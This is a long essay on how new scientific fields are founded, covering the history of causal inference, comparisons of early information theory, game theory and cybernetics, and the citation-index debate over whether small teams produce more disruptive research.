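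In 1994 Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist answered an even older question about instrumental variables, which Philip Wright, Sewall's father, had introduced in 1928. An instrumental variable changes the treatment and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Suppose a clinic offers a treatment to patients chosen at random. Of the patients with an offer, 70% take the treatment and 64% recover. Of the patients without one, 30% get the treatment elsewhere and 60% recover. The offer raised the share of patients treated by 40 points and the recovery rate by 4 points, so the treatment's effect should be $4/0.4 = 10$ points.

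Imbens and Angrist showed that if patients respond differently to the treatment, this effect is the average for those who take it only because of the offer. They had to assume monotonicity, which here means that the offer discourages nobody from taking the treatment. The do-calculus cannot produce this result, because its diagrams record which variables affect which others but not whether they increase or decrease them.

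### The dispute over graphs

Pearl credits Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, with proving that potential outcomes and causal graphs are logically equivalent, so a theorem in one is a theorem in the other. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) adds that the equivalence requires some common assumptions. Pearl compares choosing between them to choosing a coordinate system for a geometry problem. He still thinks graphs are much better, because a doctor can judge whether severity affects treatment but can hardly judge whether treatment is independent of two potential outcomes given severity. He is puzzled that some statisticians and economists disagree, and blames resistance to a new language and "allegiance to tightly guarded communities".

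Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, recommends Pearl's books and agrees that graphs help in complicated models with many variables. But he argues that economists mostly use a few standard research designs with few variables, and that they long ago settled what to adjust for in these designs. He adds that graphs do not easily express assumptions such as monotonicity. His main complaint is that the books on graphs analyse "toy" models and contain no substantial empirical examples, so economists can't see from them what they would gain by using graphs.

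This complaint is fair about Pearl's books but less so about *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, which tests its methods on data about foreign investment, fertility and other topics. Imbens also points out that economists adopted regression discontinuity, another method from outside their field, once they saw good examples. The method compares people just above and just below a cutoff, such as a pass mark. Psychologists developed it in the early 1960s, but economists hardly knew of it until the early 2000s. This forty-year delay gives some support to Pearl's complaint about closed communities.

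Some disagreements go beyond notation. Rubin thinks it makes no sense to talk about causes without an intervention, while Pearl is willing to treat race as a cause. Pearl and Robins differ over how much to assume. Pearl's standard model assumes that the unmeasured influences on different variables are independent. Richardson and Rotnitzky point out that this is stricter than Robins's model, and that no randomized trial could detect a violation. The difference matters when researchers want to divide an effect into a direct part and a part that works through another variable. Robins and Sander Greenland concluded in 1992 that even experiments cannot in general determine this division. Pearl showed in 2001 how to calculate it under his extra assumptions, which Robins considers unscientific.

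### What separation cost and bought

None of the later groups took very long to produce its theory once it had started:

| Founders | Setting | First dated work | Main publication | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | Testing company | 1970 | 1974 | 4 |
| Robins | Occupational medicine | 1982 | 1986 | 4 |
| Glymour, Spirtes and Scheines | Philosophy | 1982 | 1993 | 11 |
| Pearl and students | Computer science | 1986 | 1995 | 9 |

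The figures are counted from Rubin's thesis on matching similar people and Pearl's paper on d-separation, and other starting points would change them by a few years. Yet getting from Wright's diagrams to Pearl's calculus took more than seventy years. For most of that time, between the groups, few or no people were working on a general theory.

Some of the delay came from researchers not knowing about each other. Neyman's notation was fifty-one years old when Rubin applied it outside experiments. Spirtes and colleagues called Robins's g-formula the manipulated density, and Pearl called it the truncated factorization. Spirtes and colleagues did know about Rubin's framework, but took years to realise how it was connected to their own. People also forgot what earlier groups had worked out. In 1992 the economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth argued about what the $a$ in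 equations like Haavelmo's means, and each quoted Haavelmo to prove the other wrong.

Later contact between the groups helped. Scheines thought that combining his group's work with Pearl's produced something "much more fertile than the sum of its parts". *Causal diagrams for epidemiologic research* (1999), by Greenland, Pearl and Robins, introduced graphs to epidemiologists four years after Pearl's 1995 paper and used them to find mistakes in the field's traditional tests for confounding. Epidemiologists adopted graphs quickly after that. Uptake was slower in other fields. Rubin's approach became popular among economists and political scientists about twenty years after his 1974 paper, and in 2018 Pearl told Amstat News that he was impatient with statisticians' slow progress.

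But one larger field probably wouldn't have done better, because it would naturally have been part of statistics, and most statisticians thought the problem had no solution. In the mid-1970s Rubin had lunch with Neyman at Berkeley and suggested using potential outcomes outside experiments. Neyman replied that causality was "far too speculative" without randomization and proposed that they talk about astronomy. Robins met the same view in his classes. If Neyman had been choosing which projects to fund, later researchers might have had nothing to combine.

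This opinion probably did less to hold the founders back because they worked mostly outside statistics departments. Rubin taught a course in Princeton's statistics department for several years, but his main job was at the testing company, and Glymour had a new philosophy department where he could hire almost anyone. The Office of Naval Research, which had funded Tucker's game theory project, also supported the Carnegie Mellon group, and later both Pearl and Imbens. Spirtes and colleagues wrote in their preface that no existing discipline fitted their work. According to Carnegie Mellon's *About Tetrad*, hundreds of philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists now work on the ideas that the group of four started.

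## The four cases compared, and what successful cases leave out

Small teams did the founding work in information theory, game theory, cybernetics and causal inference, but the four fields have little else in common.

| | Information theory | Game theory | Cybernetics | Causal inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Founding team** | Shannon | Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Two teams, five people in all | Four separate groups, each with a handful of people at most |
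| **Setting** | Telephone company's laboratory | Institute for Advanced Study and Princeton University | Universities, then the Macy conferences | Testing company, occupational medicine, philosophy, computer science |
| **Funder** | AT&T, mostly for other work | The two institutions; the Navy and Air Force from the late 1940s | Macy Foundation for the meetings; later mostly the Air Force | Employers; the Office of Naval Research for some |
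| **Time to formalism** | 9 years | 18 years, under 3 of them joint work | No shared formalism; 13–16 years to Ashby's law | 4–11 years per group; over 70 from Wright to Pearl |
| **Time to uptake** | 3–5 years | About 5 among mathematicians, over 40 among economists | Other fields took the tools separately | A little over 4 for graphs in epidemiology, about 20 for potential outcomes in economics |
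| **Effect of growth** | Many papers off the central problem, but also good codes | Nash's equilibrium and Shapley's fair shares within ten years | More subjects, no common theory | Proofs that the rules were complete; groups combined their methods |

Every team also built on unfinished work by earlier researchers. Shannon had Hartley's logarithmic measure of information, von Neumann had Borel's idea of a strategy, Wiener had the engineers' mathematics of feedback, and Pearl had Wright's diagrams.

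Three of the fields began close to a practical problem. Telephone engineers needed to know how much a line could carry, Wiener and Bigelow were working on anti-aircraft fire, and lawyers asked Robins whether a chemical had made a worker ill. In the fourth, game theory, von Neumann started from parlour games and Morgenstern from a puzzle about foresight. McCulloch and Pitts had no practical problem either, yet they proved a theorem and Wiener's team did not. It may matter more that the founders had small cases whose answers they could check, such as a noisy telegraph, a hand of poker or a table of recoveries. Agency research has at least one such case, the five-and-ten problem, in which everyone agrees that the agent should take the ten.

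It is less clear whether the founders were free from short deadlines. Shannon, von Neumann and Wiener were all doing urgent war work, but nobody set Shannon or von Neumann a deadline for the theory itself. Rubin and Glymour had jobs that gave them unusual freedom. Wiener's ideas about purpose came out of a weapons project, so at most three of the four fields had founders who were free from short deadlines. This freedom was clearly not enough to produce a common theory, because von Foerster's laboratory had it for twelve years and didn't produce one.

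Nearby colleagues who were not co-authors helped most in game theory, where they helped both von Neumann and the Princeton students who came after him. Shannon's colleagues shared his practical problem but could not follow his theory. In causal inference, the obvious colleagues were statisticians, but most of them considered the problem hopeless. The founders of cybernetics had the most distinguished colleagues but never agreed on a theorem.

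### How many small teams failed?

The four cases don't show that small teams are good at founding fields, because people mostly remember the teams that succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 small teams and 10 large ones each try to found a field, and that every team has a 1% chance. On average, 10 small teams and 0.1 large ones would succeed. Small teams would then account for $10/10.1$, or about 99%, of the new fields, even though each had the same chance as a large team.

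Large teams could even be much better without this being obvious from the historical record. The next table, also invented, keeps small teams' chance of success at 1% and varies only the large teams' chance.

| Large team's chance | Fields from small teams | Fields from large teams | Small teams' share | Chance that four random fields all had small founding teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 99% | 96% |
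| 5% | 10 | 0.5 | 95% | 82% |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 83% | 48% |

So even if large teams were twenty times better than small ones, the chance that all four founding teams would be small would be half what it would be if large teams were no better. Four cases would therefore give us little evidence about which is true, even if they had been picked at random.

A funder might care more about successes per researcher. If a small team has 3 people and a large one has 100, the small teams employ 3,000 people and produce ten fields, or one per 300 people. Ten large teams, each with a 20% chance of success, employ 1,000 people and produce two fields, or one per 500 people. The small teams would then be the better use of people, even though each is far less likely to succeed. Calculating the real rates would require knowing how many teams tried and failed. Those teams are hard to count, since a group that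 spends six years on a definition and gives up may publish very little.

The same problem affects lists of what great laboratories had in common. Bell Labs, RAND and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center all gave researchers a lot of freedom. Many laboratories that nobody writes about presumably did too, and without comparing them we can't tell whether the freedom helped. It is also unclear how large these groups were, since Bell Labs had more than 3,000 employees but its researchers often worked in units of two to five.

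According to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's *Collaboration and the Evolution of Disciplines* (2019), research that crosses disciplines does not succeed more on average, but its results vary more. It should therefore be common among both the great successes and the failures, and anyone who looks only at the successes will overrate it. The four foundings could also mislead in this way, because many of the people involved crossed disciplines.

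### Theories that several people found at once

Some theories had several independent founders, which shows roughly how much depended on any one of them. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any formula of elementary logic is valid. To prove that no such procedure exists, someone first had to define "mechanical procedure". Alonzo Church at Princeton did this with a notation for functions, building on work with his students, and published his result in the spring of 1936. Turing, working alone in Cambridge, submitted his paper that May. He defined the term with an imaginary machine that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. In October Emil Post in New York submitted a description of an almost identical device, which he had thought of independently of Turing.

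These definitions look different, but exactly the same functions count as computable under each. Turing proved this for his and Church's in an appendix that August. This agreement is good evidence that they had found the right definition. Without Turing, the answer to Hilbert's question would still have been published, but people might have taken longer to believe it. The logician Kurt Gödel had found Church's proposal unsatisfactory and was convinced only by Turing's.

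Algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a single string of symbols, also had three founders. The measure is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. If $U$ is a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$, then the information in string $x$ is

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but almost certainly no short program can print the results of a million coin tosses, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

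The measure seems to depend on the choice of computer, but the central theorem shows that it hardly does:

1. Take another universal computer $V$. Some program of fixed length $c$ makes $U$ imitate $V$.
2. Put that program in front of the shortest program that prints $x$ on $V$. The combination prints $x$ on $U$.
3. So $K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$, where $c$ is the same for every $x$. The argument also works with the computers swapped.

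Ray Solomonoff, who wanted a general method of prediction, circulated the idea in a 1960 report and published it in full in 1964. AIXI's weighting of programs by length comes from his work. Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, who was interested in information and randomness, published the same idea in 1965, and Gregory Chaitin, a student in New York, followed in 1966. Without Solomonoff, the theory would have arrived perhaps five years later, but Chaitin's absence would not have delayed it.

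These cases are also successes, so they can't show how often small teams fail. But they suggest when extra people are worth having. If attempts are independent and, on average, three of them would find a given theory, the chance that nobody finds it is only about 5%, so doubling the number of attempts mostly produces duplicates. If the average is 0.1, doubling the attempts raises the chance of at least one success from about 10% to 18%. Nobody knows which situation agency research is in. Computability in 1936 looks like the first, while the coding theorem may have been closer to the second, since seven other people had Shannon's capacity formula and none is known to have found the theorem.

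### Two theories that spread and disappointed

General systems theory began with Ludwig von Bertalanffy, a biologist from Vienna who wanted laws that would hold for systems of every kind. In 1954 he started a society to look for them, together with the economist Kenneth Boulding, the mathematician Anatol Rapoport and Ralph Gerard, the physiologist from the Macy conferences. They hoped to find the same mathematics in different sciences. For example, the equation

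$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r x\left(1 - \frac{x}{M}\right)$$

describes growth that slows down as $x$ approaches a limit $M$. It fits bacteria in a dish and, roughly, the spread of a new product. But the bacteria run out of food and the product runs out of customers, and knowing that the two curves match doesn't help much with either. The society still exists under another name, and people in management and ecology talk about systems partly because of this movement. It never acquired a central theorem that most of its members used.

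Catastrophe theory did have one. The French mathematician René Thom, who worked at a research institute outside Paris with no teaching duties, set the theory out in a 1972 book. The theory describes how smooth changes in conditions can cause sudden jumps in behaviour. Thom's theorem states that when a system settles where some smooth quantity is lowest, and at most four factors control that quantity, there are essentially only seven typical kinds of jump.

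Christopher Zeeman, a mathematician at the University of Warwick, applied one kind, the cusp, to an angry and frightened dog. Let $x$ run from fleeing (negative) to attacking (positive), let $b$ be the excess of rage over fear, and let $a$ be larger when the dog feels a lot of both. The dog settles where

$$V(x) = \tfrac14 x^4 - \tfrac12 a x^2 - b x$$

has a low point, which requires $x^3 - ax - b = 0$. If $a$ is 3 and $b$ starts well below zero, the dog flees. As $b$ rises the dog keeps fleeing until $b$ reaches 2, when the low point it was in disappears at $x = -1$. The dog then jumps to $x = 2$ and attacks. If it calms down, it goes on attacking until $b$ has fallen to −2.

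Zeeman and others used similar models for stock market crashes and prison riots, and magazines and newspapers eagerly took up the theory. In 1977 the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked these applications in *Nature*. One difficulty is that nobody can measure $V$ for a dog or a prison. Thom's theorem also describes the shape of the jump only near one point and only after some unknown stretching of the scales, so it seldom gives a number to test. Interest in the social applications soon faded. Mathematicians still use the classification, and physicists use it to describe the bright lines that sunlight makes on the floor of a swimming pool.

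Catastrophe theory therefore passes the test for a formal field. Thom worked under much the same conditions as von Neumann and had a theorem that strangers could extend, but most people outside mathematics who tried to use the theory got little from it. Someone could likewise prove a good theorem about agents and find that nobody can measure the quantities in it. The many applications of catastrophe theory probably harmed its reputation, but they did not undermine Thom's mathematics.

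### What sociologists learned from studying groups

Sociologists have looked for patterns across many founding groups. *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work* (Hackett, Parker and colleagues, 2017) describes Belver Griffith and Nicholas Mullins's 1972 proposal that small, emotional and intensely interacting "coherent groups" are the main source of scientific change, and that larger networks grow up around them. It also describes how a new specialty usually develops. Researchers in several places independently start on similar problems, notice each other's publications, begin to talk, and gradually agree on problems and definitions. Causal inference developed much like this, but the definitions in Shannon's theory were in place before a community formed around it.

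Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, studied the phage group, biologists and physicists who worked on viruses that infect bacteria and helped to found molecular biology. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, sets out the four stages of the resulting model:

1. Two or more scientists come to see a problem in a new way, perhaps without being in contact.
2. Pairs and threes start to talk regularly. The process goes no further without some breakthrough.
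3. A cluster forms at one or a few institutions, normally with at least three PhDs and some students.
4. The students succeed elsewhere, and the cluster becomes a specialty with regular training and recruitment.

Mullins thought that a group needs a theoretical programme, an organiser, money and somewhere to train students to get through these stages. Princeton's game theorists had all four. He also thought that most groups fail and have no effect on science. This is about the closest thing in the literature to a failure rate for small groups, but it isn't a measurement. Harvey points out that Mullins supported the wider use of his model with only a few unsystematic examples.

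The phage group's leader was Max Delbrück, the physicist turned biologist who thought little of the one Macy conference he attended. The memoir *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* reports that in 1945 he organised a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory near New York, which ran for 26 years in a row. Up to 1953 the field drew about as many recruits from the physical sciences as from biology. Delbrück later tried again with *Phycomyces*, a fungus that responds to light. According to the same memoir, in 1965 he began the first of eight summer workshops at Cold Spring Harbor, which attracted more than 100 people in all. Nothing on the scale of molecular biology came of it. The leader, the place and the summer gatherings were the same, so they cannot have been enough to produce the first success. The choice of problem probably mattered a great deal. Phages are much simpler than a fungus,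 and in 1945 nobody knew what genes were made of.

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) treats the founding of fields as a kind of social movement. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the theory's four propositions in his interview with Frickel, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014). A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are unhappy with the mainstream of their field. It is more likely to succeed if it has money, jobs and prestige, if its members have places to meet recruits, and if they present their ideas in ways that appeal to people already in the field.

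Cybernetics fits most of this list. Wiener and von Neumann were famous, the Macy Foundation paid for the meetings, and feedback interested people in a dozen subjects. Its ideas spread widely even though the field had no shared theorem. Robins, by contrast, was an outsider to statistics, and he had his main result years before a major statistics journal published his work on the problem. The propositions seem to explain why people adopt a formalism better than they explain who finds one.

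Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies cannot produce general conclusions by themselves. He wanted to compare movements across disciplines and over decades, but had not worked out how to identify them systematically. Chubin (1985), who had collected more than 300 studies of research communities in *Beyond Invisible Colleges*, had a similar difficulty because the boundaries of a specialty depend on who draws them. He also quotes the sociologist David Edge's suspicion that a specialty may have done its best work by the time anyone studies it. Parker (2025) avoided this delay by following one group of theorists in sustainability science for fifteen years, and found that faith, solidarity and fun mattered to their work. However, the study covers only one group, which had already established its reputation.

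A better study would list new theory groups as they form, including the unpromising ones, and check twenty years later which had produced work that people outside the group use. It would have to record team sizes at the start, before anyone knew which groups would found fields.

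## Whether small teams produce more new directions: the citation evidence

Researchers have compared team sizes with citations across tens of millions of papers, but nobody has yet followed new theory groups from their beginnings to see which ones go on to found fields. Unlike histories of successful foundings, the comparison includes failures, since most of the papers came to little. It does require a way to tell from citations which papers started something new, and researchers disagree about how to do that. In October 2026 one group reported that large teams are more disruptive than small ones, and another replied the same month that the first group's measure was faulty.

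### The disruption index

Most of the dispute concerns the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017 to study patents. If later papers cite a work and ignore the works it built on, it has presumably replaced them. If they cite it together with those works, it has presumably developed them. Let $F$ be the number of later papers that cite only the work, $B$ the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and $R$ the number that cite at least one of its references but not the work itself. Then

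$$D = \frac{F - B}{F + B + R},$$

which runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a paper has one reference. Of 100 later papers, 60 cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the reference, so $D$ is $40/100 = 0.4$. Now suppose the paper had also cited a famous work that 200 other papers cite. $R$ rises to 220 and $D$ falls to $40/300$, or 0.13, although the idea is the same. If ten of the 60 papers also cite the famous work, they move from $F$ to $B$ and $D$ falls again, to 0.07.

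*A proposal to improve the calculation of the disruption index* (2024) confirms that $R$ is usually very large and pushes most scores close to zero. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023) adds that a few famous references can hide that a paper is disruptive.

The index still agrees fairly well with expert opinion. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, asked 20 scholars to name disruptive and developing papers in their fields. The papers named as disruptive had an average score of 0.21, compared with −0.01 for those named as developing. A developing paper can be very good. One of the lowest scores, about −0.6, belongs to a 1995 paper that reported producing a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted in the 1920s, and this work earned a share of a Nobel Prize.

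The index may not be able to detect the founding of a field. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and its Most Cited Reference*, show that the index mainly compares a paper with its most-cited reference, because that reference has on average 40% of all the citations the paper's references receive. Turing's paper on computability scores 0.71 against Gödel's 1931 paper, and Nash's 1951 article scores 0.28 against von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. Turing helped to found a field and Nash reshaped an existing one, but the index cannot distinguish these two kinds of contribution.

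### The 2019 result

Wu and colleagues collected data on more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects, including 42 million papers published between 1954 and 2014, 5 million US patents and 16 million software projects. They could calculate the disruption index for about 24 million of the papers, half of the patents and only 26,900 of the software projects. In all three groups, disruption fell as team size increased. Among papers with one author, 8.6% were in the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of papers with ten authors. If team size made no difference, both figures would be 5%.

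Small teams might produce more disruptive papers because different people work in them. Wu and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same author, controlling for year and field, and disruption still fell with team size. The difference might also arise because small teams do theory and large ones do experiments. To test this, Wu and colleagues split 4,258 papers from a preprint archive into those with figures and those without, since theoretical papers tend to have fewer figures. Disruption fell with team size in both groups. The number of figures is a rough sign of whether a paper is theoretical, but this test is the part of the study closest to agency research.

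The pattern held in 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science. The database leaves out conference proceedings, where researchers in those fields mostly publish, and the forums where much agency research appears. The words "theory", "model" and "hypothesis" are more common in the titles of developing papers, while "tool", "device" and "technique" are more common in the titles of disruptive ones. So the index may be better at detecting new instruments than new theories.

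### Longer reference lists and longer waits

*The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2023) raised the first major objection. Researchers publish more papers every year and cite more works in each, which raises $R$ and pushes scores towards zero. An average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Teams grew over the same period, so large teams could seem less disruptive merely because their papers are newer and have longer reference lists. Wu and colleagues had accounted for the year of publication but not the number of references.

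Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts*, found a natural experiment in the journal *PNAS*, which from 2011 let authors choose a longer, online-only format and reviewed both formats the same way. The long articles averaged 57 references and the ordinary ones 41. The two groups had similar team sizes and citation counts, but the long articles had disruption scores slightly closer to zero. The extra references accounted for the whole difference.

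They then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995–2015, accounting for the numbers of references and citations. Disruption now rose with team size, but an article with 25 authors scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than one with two. Petersen and colleagues consider this difference noise. They also object that the 2019 study mostly reported percentiles. So many scores lie close to zero that a tiny change in a score can move a paper past millions of others.

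Wu and two members of the same Pittsburgh and Zhejiang group replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). Petersen and colleagues had counted only citations from a paper's first five years, but small teams' papers tend to attract their citations later. Using the same statistical model, Lin and colleagues also found that large teams did better over five years, but small teams did better with ten or more years of citations. In a single set of papers from 2005, large teams likewise did better after five years and small teams after twenty.

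### 320 analyses of the same papers

By this point the two sides differed in their data, their citation windows and the factors they accounted for, so nobody could tell which choice mattered. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran all 320 combinations of the disputed choices on 108,322 papers from 2000–2005. They reproduced both sides' results from the same papers. Disruption fell as team size increased in 222 of the analyses and rose in 38. The other 60 results were not statistically significant.

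Moving from a five-year citation window to the longest one changed the average estimate only slightly, and in favour of large teams, the opposite of what Lin and colleagues' reply suggests. Three other analytical choices mattered much more: whether to compare papers by the same author, whether to account for citations, and how many references a later paper must share before it counts towards $B$.

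Leibel and Bornmann then kept only the 60 analyses they could defend, all of which compared papers by the same author, took account of citations and used at least ten years of citation data. Disruption fell with team size in 58 of the 60, but by an average of only 0.0091 standard deviations per additional author. Going from two authors to seven would therefore lower the score by about 5% of a standard deviation, compared with a difference of about 30% between a typical author and one at the edge of the most disruptive tenth. Leibel and Bornmann conclude that for practical purposes small and large teams contribute about equally.

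They could not decide whether to adjust for the number of references, so they ran the analysis with and without the adjustment. If long reference lists are just a habit of large teams, one should adjust for them. But someone with a really new idea may have little to cite. The physicist Jorge Hirsch's 2005 paper proposing the h-index, a measure of a researcher's output, had six references and led to many further papers. If small teams have more ideas like this, their short lists are part of the effect of team size, and adjusting for them would hide it. For this reason, Pearl's criterion for adjustment rules out variables that the treatment, here team size, affects.

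The result also has two limits. First, about four-fifths of the papers are in biology or medicine, because the database covers those fields' references best. Second, it compares averages. Even if the average difference is small, there could still be a large difference among the few papers with extreme scores, where founding papers are most likely to be. On a scale from −100 to 100, the standard deviation of the scores is 1.4, but the highest score is 93.

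### A new measure and the opposite result

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, reject the standard index. Their main data are 47 million papers published before 2020. They first randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were about as long as those of single-author papers. When they recalculated the index, disruption rose with team size instead of falling.

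The deletion probably favours large teams. Suppose a paper has 30 references, one of which is its real predecessor, and the procedure keeps ten. The predecessor is kept only one time in three. When it is deleted, papers that cite both works can move from $B$ to $F$, which makes the paper look more disruptive. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion raises scores, so they compare only the direction of the slope. But larger teams generally lose more references, while solo papers lose none, so deletion affects the slope too.

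It is also uncertain how much of the original result long reference lists can explain. Huang and Xie's supplement shows that in every decade solo papers had more references on average than papers with two to five authors. In the 1980s, solo papers averaged 24.7 references and four-author papers averaged 20.1. These averages can mislead because many solo papers have very short lists, where the index is highest, and a few have very long ones. Still, among papers with one to five authors from the same decade, the average number of references does not simply rise with team size.

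Their second approach is a new measure, the one-reference disruption index, or 1D. It scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the results. If $n$ is the number of references, and $F_r$, $B_r$ and $R_r$ are the three counts for reference $r$ alone, then

$$\text{1D} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_r \frac{F_r - B_r}{F_r + B_r + R_r}.$$

In the earlier example, the paper scores 0.4 against its first reference. None of the 80 papers that cite it also cite the famous work, so it scores $80/280$, or 0.29, against that work. The average is 0.34, so the extra reference lowers the score much less than before, when $D$ fell to 0.13.

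On this measure, average disruption rises from 0.19 for papers with one author to 0.25 for papers with ten or more. Huang and Xie tested the measure on six lists of recognised breakthroughs. Each score below is the chance that a measure ranks a random paper from the list higher than a random ordinary paper, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| List | Papers | Standard index | 1D |
|---|---|---|---|
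| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Nobel Prizes | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* breakthroughs of the year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

These results are impressive, but prizes go to important papers, which need not be disruptive. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) returns to the prize-winning paper on the Bose–Einstein condensate, which reported a condensate made from sodium shortly after another team had made a much smaller one from rubidium. The sodium paper's standard score is −0.55, but its 1D is +0.61. It scores −0.59 against the rubidium paper, on which it most obviously builds, and close to +1 against older papers about magnetic and optical traps. 1D gives all of these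 references equal weight. Of 107 Nobel papers that the standard index classes as developing, 106 have a positive 1D.

The cause is partly arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 papers cite a work, and one of its references has only 100 citations. Even if all 100 papers citing the reference also cite the newer work, the score is $(900 - 100)/1000 = 0.8$. Most papers have many little-known references, so a heavily cited paper gets a high 1D almost automatically. Prize-winning papers attract many citations, and large teams' papers attract somewhat more than small teams' do. Citation counts could therefore explain part of both main findings in Huang and Xie. They showed that prize-winning papers cannot be identified by their number of references, but did not run the same check on the number of citations.

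Lin and colleagues also found that 1D rises with the length of the reference list when team size is constant, so it may have its own bias in favour of large teams. Huang and Xie had found the same rise, but thought it might reflect real differences between papers. Lin and colleagues then compared papers with equal numbers of references, in a set of 9.4 million, and found that team papers were more likely than single-author papers to be in the most developing 5%. They give no matching figure for the most disruptive 5%, which would be better evidence about new directions.

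Another reason for caution about the 2019 figures is that they left out papers nobody had cited. In Huang and Xie's data, 39% of solo papers and 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors had no citations. If the same shares applied to the 2019 data, about 5.2% of all solo papers and 1.2% of all ten-author papers would have been among the most disruptive, and the ratio would fall from about six to a little over four.

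### New concepts instead of disruption

Lin and Wu (2023), in *Small Teams Propel Fresh Ideas in Science and Technology*, looked for new directions without using the disruption index. They took a large list of scientific concepts and checked which of 88 million papers was the first to have each one in its title. Papers with two authors were the most likely to introduce a concept, and the chance fell steadily as teams grew larger. The correlation with team size was only −0.002, partly because fewer than one paper in 200 introduces any concept. The method misses concepts that aren't on the list, so it too records only successes.

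Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, mapped which concepts appear together in the same paper. Sometimes a paper directly connects two concepts that were previously linked only through a long chain of others. This turns the chain into a loop, and they call the unexplored combinations inside it a gap. For example, in 1994 Leonard Adleman used DNA molecules to solve a puzzle about finding a route through a network. Before that, the map linked computational work on DNA to such puzzles only through DNA sequencing, image processing and Boolean circuits. Adleman's paper joined the two ends and opened the field of DNA computing. Just over two years later, another paper closed the gap by connecting DNA computing directly to Boolean circuits.

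Kedrick and colleagues found that only 0.84% of papers open a gap in a map of concepts. These papers come disproportionately from smaller, less established teams whose members work near each other. They receive fewer citations than comparable papers in the first five years but more over twenty, which gives some support to the argument for waiting longer before judging a paper. A gap is only a pattern in the map, though, and most gaps presumably do not lead to a new field.

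Large teams seem to do better when everyone already knows what the problem is. In *Speed and impact of team science during urgent societal events* (Coles, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026), advocates of big and small teams jointly studied papers about three events: the release of ChatGPT, the COVID-19 pandemic and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Larger teams received more citations. They also published slightly sooner, although both groups of advocates had expected them to be slower, and teams of more than about 49 authors began to lose speed. The study was a pilot and did not measure whether the papers contained new ideas.

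### From authors on a paper to founders of a field

The tests that don't use the disruption index weakly favour small teams. With the index, the average difference is tiny, and its direction depends on the version of the index. The large difference that Wu and colleagues found among the most disruptive papers may be real, but nobody has tested it while properly accounting for both references and citations. I would not choose a team size based on this evidence.

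All of these studies count the authors on a paper, and that number is a poor guide to how joining a team would change someone's work. Comparing papers by the same author helps, but people choose their collaborators to suit the project. A researcher might work alone on a strange idea and join a team for a familiar problem. The solo papers would then be more disruptive even if a partner would have improved them.

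Authorship is also a poor record of who helped. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* lists Morgenstern as an author, though von Neumann did all the mathematics. It does not list Israel Halperin, who listened to von Neumann work out the theory in the mornings. Nash's 1951 article counts as the work of one person, though he was part of a growing group of game theorists at Princeton. A large field can produce many solo papers, so the effect of a field's size is a separate question from the effect of team size.

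Many founding publications are missing from the 2019 study's data. The main data begin in 1954, after Shannon's paper and the 1943 papers on feedback and neurons appeared. The study covers only journal articles, so it also excludes von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, and *Causation, Prediction, and Search*.

Equal scores per paper also do not mean equal results per researcher. If teams of two and teams of seven took the same time to produce equally disruptive papers, fourteen people would produce seven papers working in pairs and two working in sevens. In practice, large teams often divide up work that two people could not do, and their members may work on several papers at once. The citation data do not record how much time anyone spent.

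A funder who prefers small teams could also end up with less disruptive work than expected. Wu and colleagues examined nearly 480,000 papers from 2004–2014 that acknowledged money from large public funders in the United States, Europe, China and Japan. Small teams with this money were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be cautious, applicants may write proposals to please them, or teams may feel bound to the plan they promised. This finding also relies on the disputed index, but it is consistent with the cases of Shannon and Rubin, who never had to propose their theories to a funder because their employers were paying them for other work.

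## Whether larger fields advance faster

A field made up entirely of small teams can still publish more than anyone in it can read. Researchers have studied the effect of a field's size by looking at citations, paper counts, the deaths of leading scientists and economic growth. None of these measures theoretical progress directly, and most of the evidence comes from fields far larger than agency research.

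### Too many papers to notice the good ones

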